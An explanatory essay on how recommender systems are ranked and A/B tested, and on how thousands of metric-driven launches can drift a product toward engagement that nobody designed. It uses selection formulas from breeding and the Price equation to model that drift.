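# A/B Testing in Recommender Systems and the Undesigned Drift Toward Engagement

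## Recommender systems, A/B tests and the claim to be tested

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a service sees, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube or a phone notification. Large services need one because they hold more items than anyone can look at. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan (2023) cites Instagram's figure that users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, before the company began ranking them.

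Companies revise their recommender systems constantly and settle many questions by experiment. In an A/B test, a company assigns some users at random to a changed version of the product, leaves others with the current one, and compares what the two groups do. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the method, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) list Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Netflix and Twitter among the companies that run thousands to tens of thousands of such experiments every year.

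The claim to be tested is about the combined effect of those experiments. A company that keeps thousands of changes because each one raised its metrics may end up with a product that holds people's attention more tightly than anyone planned. It may also hold their attention more tightly than they would choose, and this may happen before anyone with the power to object notices. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Understanding them requires knowing how items reach users and how changes reach the product.

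### How a post reaches its place in the feed

Facebook (2021) explained its system through a hypothetical user named Juan. Since Juan last logged in, his friend Wei has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel, his friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run, a Page he follows has published an article on viewing the Milky Way, and a cooking group has shared four sourdough recipes. The candidate pool includes these posts and everything else his friends, groups and Pages have shared since his last login. The system also adds back some older posts that it ranked for Juan on an earlier visit but he never saw, and some he did see that have since started a conversation among his friends. The pool averages more than 1,000 posts per user per day.

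That is too many for the most powerful models, so a lightweight model first cuts the pool to about 500. The ranking model then takes the remaining posts one at a time and estimates how likely Juan is to like each one, comment on it, share it or respond in other ways. It uses facts such as the type of post, its age, whether he and the author have marked each other as family, and how often he has interacted with her before. If he often responds to Saanvi and her video is from this morning, the model predicts a high chance that he will like it.

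The system now has several predictions per post and only one feed to fill. Facebook combines them in a weighted sum,

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

where each Y is one predicted response, each w is the ranking weight for that response, and V is the score that orders the feed. The predictions can disagree. In Facebook's example Juan is more likely to like Saanvi's video than the Milky Way article, but more likely to share the article.

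Some invented numbers show how much then hangs on the weights. Let a like count 1, a comment 5 and a share 10. Suppose the model gives the video probabilities of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01 for those three responses, and the article 0.08, 0.01 and 0.05. The video scores 0.40 and the article 0.63, so the article goes on top. Now cut the weight on shares from 10 to 3. The video scores 0.33, the article 0.28, and the order flips. Nothing in the model's predictions about Juan has moved. Somebody has changed their mind about what a share is worth. (Facebook's stated basis for such judgments is surveys, which ask people how meaningful they found an interaction or whether a post was worth their time.)

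A last pass reorders the posts for variety, so that Juan does not get several videos in a row. After that, according to Meta, Facebook's parent company, the system mixes in recommended posts from outside his connections, and then advertisements. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, still gives the same sequence and cut to about 500 posts.

Other services differ more in which items they consider and which responses they predict than in how they calculate the score. Narayanan explains that on YouTube any video can be a candidate, and the main prediction is how long the user will watch. X (formerly Twitter) has published code for its "For You" feed, and the May 2026 release draws candidates both from accounts the user follows and from other accounts. Its model predicts fifteen responses to each post, such as liking it, pausing over it or blocking its author.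 The score is again a sum of weight times probability, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports.

### Two loops

The system records what Juan does with the feed, and the ranking model trains on these records. When it retrains, its predictions shift toward what Juan and people like him have recently responded to. This happens automatically, without anyone having to approve what the model learns.

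The three claims are about a second loop, which runs above it. Engineers build changes to the product and test them on live users, and the company then decides which to keep. A change might be a different weight on shares, a new neural network structure, a new source of candidates or a new notification schedule.

A team at Google, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, wrote the two loops down as a single nested problem for YouTube. In the inner loop, training looks for the model parameters θ that give the smallest error on a proxy reward, under some fixed configuration Φ of the system:

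θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimizes L(θ, Φ)

The configuration covers the training algorithm, the structure of the network and the reward itself, which is to say the rule for which user actions count and for how much. In the outer loop the company looks for the best configuration:

Φ* = the Φ that maximizes M(θ*(Φ)), within limits on cost

M stands for the business metrics the company ultimately cares about, which it can measure only with live users. Training the model takes hours, but collecting these metrics takes days or weeks.

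The inner loop cannot replace the outer loop. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict only clicks will have a smaller error than one trained on clicks plus satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict. The error therefore measures how well the model has learned its reward, but engineers have to find out from users whether the reward is a good one.

### The vocabulary of experiments

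Kohavi, Tang and Xu open with a case from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In 2012 an employee suggested longer headlines for advertisements. The idea sat in a backlog for more than six months until a developer coded it and showed the longer headlines to some users at random and the old ones to others. Revenue rose by 12%, which was worth over $100 million a year in the United States. The long headline was the *variant*, or changed version, and giving it to every user would be the *launch*.

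The *launch criterion* is the metric or rule used to decide whether to launch a variant. Kohavi, Tang and Xu call the central metric the overall evaluation criterion and list "fitness function" as a synonym. They give active days per user as an example. They want the metric to be measurable within a week or two and to plausibly drive progress toward the company's long-term goals, and they admit that such metrics are hard to find. A *guardrail metric* is one that a variant must not worsen, even if it improves other metrics. Software crashes are the usual example, so a new video player that increases viewing but crashes more often does not launch.

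Three kinds of measurement recur in these criteria. *Engagement* means recorded actions on items, such as a click, a like, a comment or a view. Narayanan's definition is a score "defined only in terms of the moment-to-moment actions of the user", and he adds that platforms treat it as a proxy for the things they want but cannot connect to a single post. *Time spent* is the duration of use. *Retention* is whether people keep coming back, which companies usually count as daily or monthly active users. Time spent and retention can differ, since one person may open an app for a minute every day and another for a whole evening once a week.

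Once a variant launches to all users, there is nobody left to compare them with, unless the platform keeps a *holdout group* on the old version. For example, a platform might adopt a new notification schedule but leave 1% of users on the old one for a year, then compare the two groups to measure the schedule's effect over that year. A long A/B test can also measure long-term effects, but before launch. Narayanan reports one at Facebook in which more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

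### Selection, and what "undirected" means

Selection needs variation, a test, and a way to keep what passes. In the outer loop, engineers' ideas are the variation, the A/B test is the test, and launching a variant keeps it. The launched variant becomes the current product, against which the company tests the next one.

Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, list nine such steps from DASHEN, a gaming-community app owned by the Chinese company NetEase. All nine were changes to the app's two main feeds that went to Launch Review, the company's gate for full rollout, with positive results. Eight of them raised the total time users spent on content, each by between 1.0% and 1.7%. Zhang and colleagues warn that the sum of these gains is not one measured effect. Still, an explanation of why users spend more time on the app than they used to would have to be a list of technical changes, none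 of which is a plan for the app as a whole.

*Undirected selection* here means that nobody specifies the product's accumulated behavior, even though people choose the metric, decide what to try and approve the launch. The process is more like breeding than natural selection, because a breeder who keeps the hens that lay the most eggs has a purpose but also gets whatever other traits those hens have.

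People used to write all the variants too, but this is changing. The system that Wang and colleagues built at YouTube uses Google's Gemini language models to propose changes, write the code and run the live tests. It runs about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten in an engineer-led workflow. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. One of the launches was a rewritten reward with a new signal for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. *CORAL* (2026) describes a similar loop on two large social platforms, where a language model makes changes, observes the measured effects and tries again under human supervision. At NetEase, engineers still pick which candidates go to an A/B test. This automation doesn't change the definition, which depends on whether anyone specified the result, but it does narrow the human role toward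 choosing the metric and giving final approval.

An undirected drift can still be foreseen and blameworthy, since a manager may see where a metric is leading and keep it. Nor does the presence of A/B tests prove that selection was undirected. If a team sets out to make an app hard to put down, writes variants for that purpose and launches the ones that work, then the team designed the result, however many experiments it ran. Narayanan's essay offers some support for both the undirected and the designed reading. He thinks that engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms, but he also calls the reliance on users' automatic reactions "entirely intentional", a goal that the industry calls frictionless design.

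### What would count as attention capture

If a recommender system gets better at finding videos that people are glad to have watched, they will probably watch more of them, so more use is not in itself a bad sign. *Attention capture* therefore means growth in use without a matching gain in what users, on reflection, say they want or benefit from. In an example from Narayanan, a TikTok user skips a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video that they enjoy in the moment and regret later. The system records that the user lingered, but it has no record of the regret unless somebody asks.

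On this definition, a variant that raises time spent is evidence for attention capture if survey answers about whether the time was worthwhile stay flat or fall. So is an experiment in which people who use a service less report being no worse off, or better off. Evidence against it would be a variant that raises both time spent and considered approval, or an experiment in which people given a less engaging feed end up less satisfied. Growth in use alone is not evidence either way.

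Retention falls somewhere in between. A user who regrets an evening spent in an app may not open it the next day. Narayanan thinks companies are fairly good at catching this, because their tests track how many people return. But people also return out of habit, so a rise in daily users does not show whether they are glad they came back.

Reflective judgments also have weaknesses, since few users answer surveys and some may report the taste they would like to have. But companies do collect such answers, so the comparison is possible in principle. Meta's list of the models that rank Facebook's feed includes one that predicts how long a person will view a post and one that predicts whether the person will find it worth their time. Meta groups the models by how well they indicate value and uses the top group most often. Viewing time is in the top group, and "worth your time" is in the one below.

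### The three claims

One claim is that no person or team designed the behavior that built up in these products, and that it came from repeatedly keeping changes that produced measured gains. Internal plans, targets or product reviews that describe the eventual behavior as a goal would be evidence against this claim. It would be supported by evidence that someone chose the metric for another reason and that people inside the company were surprised by the result.

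A separate claim is that the products drifted toward attention capture in the two-part sense above. This could be false even if the outcome was undesigned, since a company that selects on a good measure of satisfaction might unintentionally arrive at a product its users are thankful for. It could also be true of a product whose makers intended the outcome. Testing the claim requires comparing people's use of a product with their considered judgment of that use. A long rise in minutes per day is not sufficient evidence.

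Testing the remaining claim, that the change moved faster than oversight, requires comparing dates. Oversight here includes outside researchers, regulators, courts, and the companies' own governance, meaning the internal teams and rules that can stop or reverse a launch. For each change, the relevant dates are when users got it, when one of these bodies could see its effects, and when one of them made the company alter it. The claim is that the gaps between those dates were long compared with the few weeks a company needs to test and launch a variant. A guardrail that stopped a harmful variant before launch would be evidence against the claim, as would a rule already in force when the product changed.

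## How one experiment decides whether a change launches

From September 3 to September 10, 2026, the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou tested a new model for recommending advertisements from local businesses. Engineers sent 5% of the traffic through the new model, kept another 5% on the existing system, and compared the two. *OneLatent* (2026), the paper on the model, reports 2.6% more impressions (times an item appears on a screen) and 5.2% more spending by advertisers. By October Kuaishou had moved all its traffic to the new model. Other large platforms follow roughly the same steps from idea to full release.

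### Proposal and random assignment

A team first proposes a change and names the metrics that should show whether it worked. Colleagues may have to approve the test. Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, a September 2025 article, reports that adding reviewers can make a drastic difference to how much the company's tests reveal, partly because people then argue about an idea before it reaches users.

Random assignment means that any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the variant. One person is usually in many tests at once. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and Douyin, arranges its tests in layers so that a user's group in one doesn't affect their group in another. It keeps two tests separate when one could interfere with the other, according to DataFunSummit's *ByteDance’s A/B Testing Practices*, a talk summary. Kuaishou also kept its groups separate when it tested a new method for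 the final reordering of its main feed. *DIRECTOR* (2026) describes two groups, each with 10% of the traffic for seven days, that used the same candidate videos and the same model for evaluating proposed orderings.

Assignment can go wrong, so platforms check it before they trust a result. Spotify looks for tests where nobody saw the new version because of a faulty setup, and for groups whose sizes do not match the planned split.

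### Sample size and duration

Two random groups of users will differ a little even if the product is identical for both. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of that chance difference. For two groups of n users each,

SE = σ√(2/n)

where σ is the metric's standard deviation, meaning how much it varies from one user to the next. By convention a result is statistically significant if the groups differ by more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction. A variant with no effect will cross that line 5% of the time, and this 5% is the significance threshold, α.

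A test also needs enough power, which is the probability of reaching significance when the variant really has an effect of a given size. The usual target is 80%, and that requires a true effect δ of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives the rule that Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, recommend:

n = 16σ²/δ²

They apply it to a website where 3.7% of visitors convert, for example by making a purchase. To detect a relative improvement of 10%, from 3.7% to 4.07%, the company needs 41,642 visitors in each group. Because the formula squares δ, detecting a 0.5% improvement takes four hundred times as many, or nearly 17 million per group.

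Large platforms care about gains that small. *Adaptive Domain Scaling for Personalized Sequential Modeling in Recommenders* (2025) describes two tests on Douyin and treats a 0.5% gain in advertising value or sales as significant for a product already so well tuned. Each test lasted a week. The advertising test reached 74 million users in November 2023, and the shopping test reached 509 million in January 2024.

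How long a test runs depends on how people use the service. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities put typical durations between three days and three months. A social media platform can sometimes finish in under a week, but a travel site has to wait for people to book trips. An earlier survey of 13 organizations, which the paper cites, found that most experiments lasted two weeks or less.

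Teams are tempted to check the results every day and stop when they like what they see, but each check makes it more likely that a result will cross the threshold by chance. *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) applied a common rule of thumb for early stopping to 345 experiments from a single month. The rule would have launched 78 variants, 50 of which would have shown no significant effect if their experiments had run to the end. A rule that launched early only when eventual success was more than 90% likely picked 26 variants, 8 of which ended up neutral.

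### The primary metric and its substitutes

Most companies would like to judge every variant against one main goal, which many call the North Star metric. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) gives long-term growth and revenue as examples. Jeunen and his colleagues work at ShareChat, an Indian social media company that also tracks many supporting metrics, partly because the North Star can move too little in one test to show whether a variant is better.

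A proxy metric takes the North Star's place in the launch decision. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, a study from Netflix, explain that a good proxy is correlated with the main goal but is easier to measure or less noisy, such as engagement in place of retention. They add that this proxy can mislead because heavy users tend to stay with a service whatever the company does. Engagement and retention are therefore correlated across users, but a change that makes people click more may not make any of them stay. A company that wants loyal users can end up selecting for engagement because it responds within the week.

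Not all platforms make this substitution. The experts at the workshop broadly agreed that it is often hard to find a better guide than a short-run measurement of the goal itself, such as the number of active users during the test.

### Guardrail metrics

Spotify ships a variant if at least one success metric improves significantly and no metric, guardrails included, gets significantly worse. On Douyin, ByteDance tested "bullet screen" comments, which scroll across the video as it plays. According to DataFunSummit's summary, they increased interaction but hurt retention. A company that tracked only interaction would have counted the feature as a success.

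A guardrail can stop only the harm that the test is large enough to detect. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a 1% fall in retention has about an 8% chance of detecting a 0.2% fall, so a variant that lowers retention by 0.2% will usually pass. To address this, Spotify treats a neutral result as informative only if the test had enough users to detect a change in every relevant metric. Most neutral tests that failed this standard had enough users for several metrics but not all.

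Adding guardrails creates the opposite problem. If a harmless variant faces twenty independent guardrails, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall by luck, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. A strict veto would then block many good changes, so companies have a reason to loosen it. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system for improving recommender systems that loosens the veto in several ways. The system judges a variant mainly on the guardrails for its own area, plus a few stability metrics. It weighs the results as a whole, so a fall in one guardrail does not automatically block the variant. If a variant trips a guardrail, the system passes it to a human reviewer instead of discarding it.

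*Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) addresses variants that a team wants to launch although the test found no significant effect. It proposes estimating the expected loss from such a launch and blocking launches more often when the experiment is noisy, so that a team cannot pass a guardrail check just by running a small test. For metrics like server errors, the worst single result would decide whether the variant can launch. For others, a review board would set weights for how much a loss on one metric matters compared with a loss on another.

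*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) bases the launch decision on a weighted sum of the effects on the chosen metrics, along with the costs of launching and of rolling back. An experimenter protects a guardrail metric by giving it a very large weight. With a smaller weight, a big enough gain in other metrics can outweigh the harm to it.

### Launch review and full release

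The simplest criterion is to launch the version with the largest effect on the main metric. Chou and colleagues call such criteria decision rules and describe more elaborate ones that add a significance threshold, a proxy or a set of guardrails.

People can still decide against the measured results. Participants in the workshop agreed that measured effects are one of several inputs to a launch decision, which often also depends on judgments about costs and benefits that the metrics do not capture. In the system that *AgentX* describes, an AI agent reads the results and returns a first verdict of keep, extend or discard.

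### How often variants win, and how often the winners are false

Most ideas fail. Kohavi and colleagues collected published success rates, the share of ideas that a company believes truly improved its launch criterion, and found that they range from a third to less than a tenth.

| Source | Year published | Success rate | False positive risk at 80% power | False positive risk at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
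| Microsoft | 2009 | 33% | 6% | 20% |
| Avinash Kaushik, web analyst | 2006 | 20% | 11% | 33% |
| Bing | 2014 | 15% | 15% | 42% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 2007 to 2020 | 10% | 22% | 53% |
| Airbnb Search | 2022 | 8% | 26% | 59% |

These figures are old, and each company may have counted successes differently. Spotify's figure is more recent. In the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, about 12% of tests produce a win. Spotify also counts another 52% or so as learning, because they either find a regression that stops a launch or give a neutral result and are large enough to trust. The remaining 36% give the company nothing it can act on, usually because the setup was faulty or there were too few users. Spotify's tests include many infrastructure changes that nobody expected to please users, so its 12% is not directly comparable with the older rates.

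The last two columns of the table show the false positive risk, which is the probability that a statistically significant winner has no real effect. Many people think that this is what a p-value measures. Kohavi and colleagues found the mistake in books on A/B testing and in the documentation of a company that sells testing software. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the variant had no effect. To get from there to the false positive risk, a company needs to know how often its ideas work. With s as the success rate,

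false positive risk = (α/2)(1 − s) / [(α/2)(1 − s) + power × s]

The formula halves α because only significant improvements count as wins. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests with a success rate of 10%, α = 0.05 and 80% power. Of the 100 variants that really work, the tests detect 80. Of the 900 that do nothing, 2.5%, or 22.5, look like improvements by chance. So 22% of the company's 102.5 winners are false. With only 20% power, the tests would detect 20 real improvements and still produce 22.5 false ones, so more than half of the winners would be false.

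The formula assumes that every failed idea has zero effect. Many are harmful, and a harmful variant is less likely than a neutral one to win by luck, so the true share of false winners may be lower than the formula's estimate. Checking the data repeatedly and testing several versions of the same idea raise it. A company can reduce it by requiring stronger evidence. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi says that Airbnb's search team set α at 0.01 and repeated any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. The stricter threshold alone would cut the team's risk from 26% to about 7% under the formula, provided its tests kept 80% power.

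False winners matter because they also reach every user, and a variant with no effect on the primary metric can still change what people see.

### The winner's curse

Even changes that really improve a metric tend to look better in the test than they are. The measured gain is the true gain plus or minus chance error, and a result is more likely to pass the significance threshold when that error is positive. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

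Suppose a variant raises a metric by 1%, and the test has 50% power to detect that. The threshold for launching is then also a measured gain of 1%, so half of such tests lead to a launch. The average measured gain in those tests is about 1.4%, which overstates the true gain by about 40%. At 80% power the overstatement shrinks to about 13%, because fewer tests miss the threshold and get left out of the average.

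Kohavi and two colleagues give an extreme case from GuessTheTest, a website that shares test results. A redesigned page had apparently raised conversions by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. Three of 82 visitors converted on the old page and 12 of 75 on the new one. A test that small has about 3% power to detect a 10% improvement. Even at Microsoft's success rate of 33%, a statistically significant gain in such a test would be false 63% of the time. The three had been involved in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking.com, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen a gain near that size.

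A company that adds up the reported gains of its launches will therefore overestimate their combined effect. Chou and colleagues point out that running more tests does not help, because the bias comes from the limited number of users in each one. They propose splitting the users in each experiment, picking the winner with one part and measuring its gain in the other.

Netflix also used this method to judge the rules it uses to decide which variants to keep. Chou and colleagues reran the decisions in 123 past tests under a new rule and estimated that it would have raised the total gain in the company's main metric by 33%. Netflix adopted the new rule.

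### How many experiments companies run

Sigerson and colleagues collected yearly experiment counts for individual companies from sources published between 2020 and 2025. The counts were more than 25,000 for Booking.com, about 100,000 for Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" for Meta. They differ in what they include, and none separates tests of recommender systems from tests of page layouts, payments or server software.

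Other counts are of treatments, the variants that a test compares, and a single test may include several. Citing a 2019 report, Kohavi and colleagues write that larger companies start more than 100 treatments every business day, which is more than 25,000 a year at 250 working days.

ByteDance's figure is the largest. DataFunSummit's summary credits the company with more than 2.4 million experiments across over 500 business lines, with more than 5,000 running at once. An earlier company article, reposted on besthub.dev, gave 800,000 experiments since ByteDance's founding in 2012 and 1,500 new ones a day. ByteDance Data Platform's *How ByteDance Embeds A/B Testing into Every Stage of Product Development* gave 1.5 million and 2,000 a day. The 2.4 million looks like a running total, since 2,000 a day is only about 730,000 a year. These numbers come from accounts that also promote Volcano Engine,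 ByteDance's testing platform for other businesses, and no outside body has audited them.

In one year, more than 58 teams at Spotify ran 520 experiments on the mobile app's home screen alone. If the experiments won at the company's usual rate of 12%, about 60 changes passed their tests, or more than one a week.

### What the decision leaves out

After a launch, the company has a record of which version won and by how much. In the system that *AgentX* describes, each verdict comes with the effect on the primary metric, the state of the guardrails, the statistical method, the observation period and any caveats, but these details don't necessarily explain why the variant won.

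Suppose a new ranking model raises comments by 1%. It may have learned to show people more posts from close friends, or more posts that start quarrels, and either could produce the same result on the launch criterion. Sometimes the reported results don't even show which part of a change was responsible. Kuaishou tested a combination of two new ways of generating feed orderings, and *DIRECTOR* reports their joint effect on users but not how much each contributed.

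Because the platform assigned users at random, analysts can also compare the groups on anything it logged, and Jeunen and colleagues say supporting metrics exist partly to show how a variant affects people's experience. But somebody has to think to make the comparison, and the platform has to have collected the data. A weighted decision rule also gives a weight of zero to every metric outside its list.

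The reported results of Kuaishou's advertising test were impressions, advertisers' spending and an estimated 9.6% gain in revenue. If the extra advertisements annoyed people, the results would show this only to the extent that it lowered one of those figures within a week. A reviewer could still have raised the issue at the launch decision, but would have had to weigh a guess about users' feelings against a measured gain in revenue.

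## How many small launches add up to behavior no one chose

Computer scientists call improving something by small tested steps *hill climbing*. If altitude represents the product's score on the launch criterion, each launch is a step uphill from where the last one ended. Engineers can use this method without knowing the terrain or where the summit is, which suits a product whose users often react in ways they did not predict.

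A hill climber who watches only the altimeter still moves north or south. If the ground tends to rise toward the north, then after a few hundred steps the climber will be far north without having decided to go there. In a recommender system, "north" could be any trait that the launch criterion leaves out, such as how people feel about an evening they spent in the app.

### How far an unmeasured trait moves

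Plant and animal breeders have a formula for the *correlated response*, the change in one trait that results from selecting on another. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* applies it to a problem much like a platform's. A breeder can measure an apple's acidity with an instrument, but customers care how tart it tastes. The breeder selects on the instrument reading and wants to know how much the taste will change as a result.

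The same reasoning works for launches. Each variant has a true effect on the launch metric and a true effect on some trait u that nobody measures. Suppose for now that both kinds of effect average zero across all the variants a company tests. Four quantities then determine how far u moves:

- σ_u is the spread (standard deviation) of the variants' effects on u.
- ρ is the correlation between the variants' effects on the metric and their effects on u. It is negative if variants that raise the metric tend to lower u.
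- h is the accuracy of the test, meaning the correlation between a variant's measured effect on the metric and its true effect. With perfect measurement h is 1. If chance error is as large as the real differences between variants, h is 1/√2, or about 0.71.
- i is the selection intensity, meaning how far the average launched variant's result lies above the average of all results, in standard deviations.

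If the results are normally distributed, i depends only on the share of variants the company launches. It is 0.80 for the top half, 1.755 for the top 10% and 2.67 for the top 1%.

The launched variants' results are i standard deviations above average, but part of that is luck. Their true effects on the metric are only h × i standard deviations above average. Since effects on u follow effects on the metric with correlation ρ, the effects on u are off by ρ × h × i standard deviations. So

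average change in u per launch = ρ · h · i · σ_u

Chance error in measuring the metric is unrelated to a variant's true effect on u, so a variant that wins only by chance changes u by zero on average. A company with noisy tests will therefore drift more slowly, in good directions as well as bad ones.

### The Price equation

A more general result covers the same ground without the bell curve. George Price, an American who had worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he took up evolutionary theory, derived it for genetics. *Price's equation made clear* explains that he then generalized it to all forms of evolutionary change, with possible uses outside biology. For launches it reads

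Δu = Cov(w, u)/w̄ + E(w · d)/w̄

where w is 1 for a variant that the company launches and 0 for one that it drops, w̄ is the share launched, and d is any change in a variant's effect on u between the test and its life in the product. The left side is the average effect of the launched variants in the live product, minus the average effect of everything the company tested.

Suppose a company tests four variants with effects on u of +3, +1, −1 and −3, which average zero. If it launches the +1 and −3 variants because they did best on its metric, the launched pair averages −1. The first term gives the same result, since the covariance of w and u is −0.5 and dividing it by the share launched, 0.5, gives −1. If users later get used to the launched variants and the effects shrink, that change is included in the last term.

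*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists the breeder's equation, which predicts how a trait responds to selection, among the results that follow from Price's equation. With normally distributed effects and no change after the test, the covariance term becomes ρ · h · i · σ_u. But Price's equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of launches, whatever caused them. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, calls it purely descriptive and warns that chance can inflate the covariance. A company could use it to calculate how much its choice of launches changed u, but would still have to find out why.

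### An example with 1,000 variants

Suppose a company tests 1,000 variants and launches the 100 that do best on its metric, so i = 1.755. Suppose also that the tests are perfectly accurate (h = 1) and the correlation is weakly negative (ρ = −0.2). These numbers are invented, as are the survey figures that follow.

Each launch moves u by −0.2 × 1 × 1.755 = −0.35σ_u on average, which is much smaller than the ordinary variation between variants. About 36 of the 100 launches will improve u, so someone reviewing them one by one would see a mixed record.

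If the effects add up, the 100 launches lower u by 35σ_u on average. The standard deviation of this total is only about 10σ_u, because random variation largely cancels across launches while the average shift accumulates. The probability that u ends up higher than it started is about one in 5,000. With h = 0.71, the average drop is 25σ_u. With ρ = +0.2 and perfect tests, u rises by 35σ_u on average, so the product improves even though the company did not aim for that.

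Suppose u, the share of users who say in a survey that their time in the app was worthwhile, is near 50%, and let σ_u be 0.05 percentage points. The average launch then lowers the share by about 0.018 points. By the usual sample-size rule, a test would need roughly 130 million survey answers in each group to detect that reliably. All 100 launches together lower the share by about 1.8 points, and a test comparing the final product with the original would need only about 13,000 answers per group. So the company could survey users about every launch, find no effect each time, and still make the product noticeably worse by users' own account.

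The speed of the drift depends on how often the company selects variants. *Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits* applies the same formula to beef cattle and divides the result by a generation interval of ten years. At the rates in the example, a team that launches 60 variants a year would move u by −21σ_u in one year.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

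The example assumes that effects add up, but some launches replace earlier ones. When a new ranking model replaces last year's, the old model's effect on u disappears unless the new model has learned the same behavior. Effects can also interact. A second increase in notifications may annoy people more than the first did, or less if they have already switched notifications off. And a survey share cannot fall below zero, so its decline cannot stay linear indefinitely.

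Another assumption is that the variants' effects are normally distributed. If a few variants have very large effects and the rest have almost none, most of the movement in u comes from those few launches. A reviewer would notice them more easily than a hundred small shifts, and they would be easier to reverse.

The formula also holds ρ constant, although it can change as the company learns. Sigerson and colleagues report a workshop participant's warning about "metric gaming". A team might find that engagement after seven days correlated with engagement after sixty in past experiments, and then start sending a notification every seven days. This raises seven-day engagement in a way that has little to do with why the two measures used to move together. A correlation that was positive when the company chose its metric weakens because people are now working to move the metric.

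ρ may also change for a simpler reason. Early in a product's life, there may be many fixes that both raise the metric and please users, such as faster loading or fewer duplicate posts. Once engineers have made these, a larger share of the remaining ways to raise the metric may harm users.

### Finding the sign of ρ

Whether the product gets better or worse on u depends on the sign of ρ, which cannot be worked out by arithmetic. Comparing heavy users with light ones is a poor way to find it, as it is for judging whether engagement can stand in for retention. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, point out that this comparison can even give the wrong sign. Users who click more may also buy more, but a variant that makes headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

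A company could instead compare effects across its past tests. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), which studies A/B tests from a large technology company, treats each test as having true effects on a long-term outcome and on short-term metrics, which the company can only estimate. Both sets of estimates come from the same users, so if a few more heavy users land in the treatment group by chance, every measure that heavy users score high on will rise together. Sigerson and colleagues describe a check in which analysts randomly reshuffle users into placebo experiments with no treatment. The metrics still appear to move together across these experiments.

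This error can reverse the answer. Suppose the true effects on the metric and on u each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of −0.2. Suppose the chance errors also have a variance of 1, but with a correlation of +0.6, because active users tend to score high on both. The covariance between the two sets of estimates is then −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, and each set has a variance of 2, so the observed correlation is +0.2. In the company's records, selecting on the metric would appear to improve u when it actually makes u worse.

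Bibaut and colleagues found the distortion, though not a reversal, in Netflix's data. They compared effects on a short-term and a long-term metric across 96 treatment-control pairs. With one million users per experiment, the apparent slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. They corrected the bias by estimating the covariance of the chance errors from all users and subtracting it, which removed about 63% of the bias in the median case. Netflix uses the method to develop its metrics. It works only for outcomes that a company records, so it can't correct ρ for what users think of their time if the company never asks them.

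### Cunningham's covariances

Some evidence on the signs comes from what platforms have learned about content. Tom Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, draws on platform experiments and leaked internal documents, as well as his own experience, to describe how five properties of a post go together. They are its predicted engagement, its effect on retention, its quality (for example, whether it is accurate or a scam), its sensitivity (nudity, abuse, hate speech, extreme partisanship), and users' stated preference for it in surveys. He summarizes the relationships as a table of signs:

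| | Engagement | Quality | Sensitivity | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | + | + | 0 | + |
| Engagement | | − | + | + |
| Quality | | | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | | | | + |

The zero for retention and sensitivity is cautious. Elsewhere in the essay, Cunningham writes that sensitive content typically attracts users, so platforms often lose some retention when they limit it.

Engagement and quality both go with higher retention, but they go against each other. That is possible because correlations are not transitive. Cunningham works out what it implies for a platform that wants to predict retention. With every property in standard units, let ρₑ and ρ_q be the correlations of engagement and quality with retention, and γ the correlation between engagement and quality. The best prediction is

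retention = [(ρₑ − γρ_q) · engagement + (ρ_q − γρₑ) · quality] / (1 − γ²)

With invented values of ρₑ = 0.4, ρ_q = 0.3 and γ = −0.3, the weights are 0.54 for engagement and 0.46 for quality. A platform that cares only about retention should therefore give quality nearly as much weight as engagement. That is more than quality's own correlation of 0.3 would imply, because engaging posts are somewhat more likely to be bad.

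If variants' effects had the same correlations, the launch criterion would determine the direction of the drift. Launching the top 10% of variants by engagement would lower quality by about 0.53 standard deviations per launch, while launching the top 10% by retention would raise it by the same amount.

This transfer from posts to variants is reasonable for changes that alter which posts rank highly, such as a new ranking weight, but it gives little information about changes to page speed or notification timing. Cunningham also points to a problem with the evidence that quality and engagement are negatively related. A platform that already penalizes low-quality posts will show them only if they are engaging enough to overcome the penalty. Among the posts people see, the low-quality ones will then tend to be more engaging, even if quality and engagement are unrelated in the full pool.

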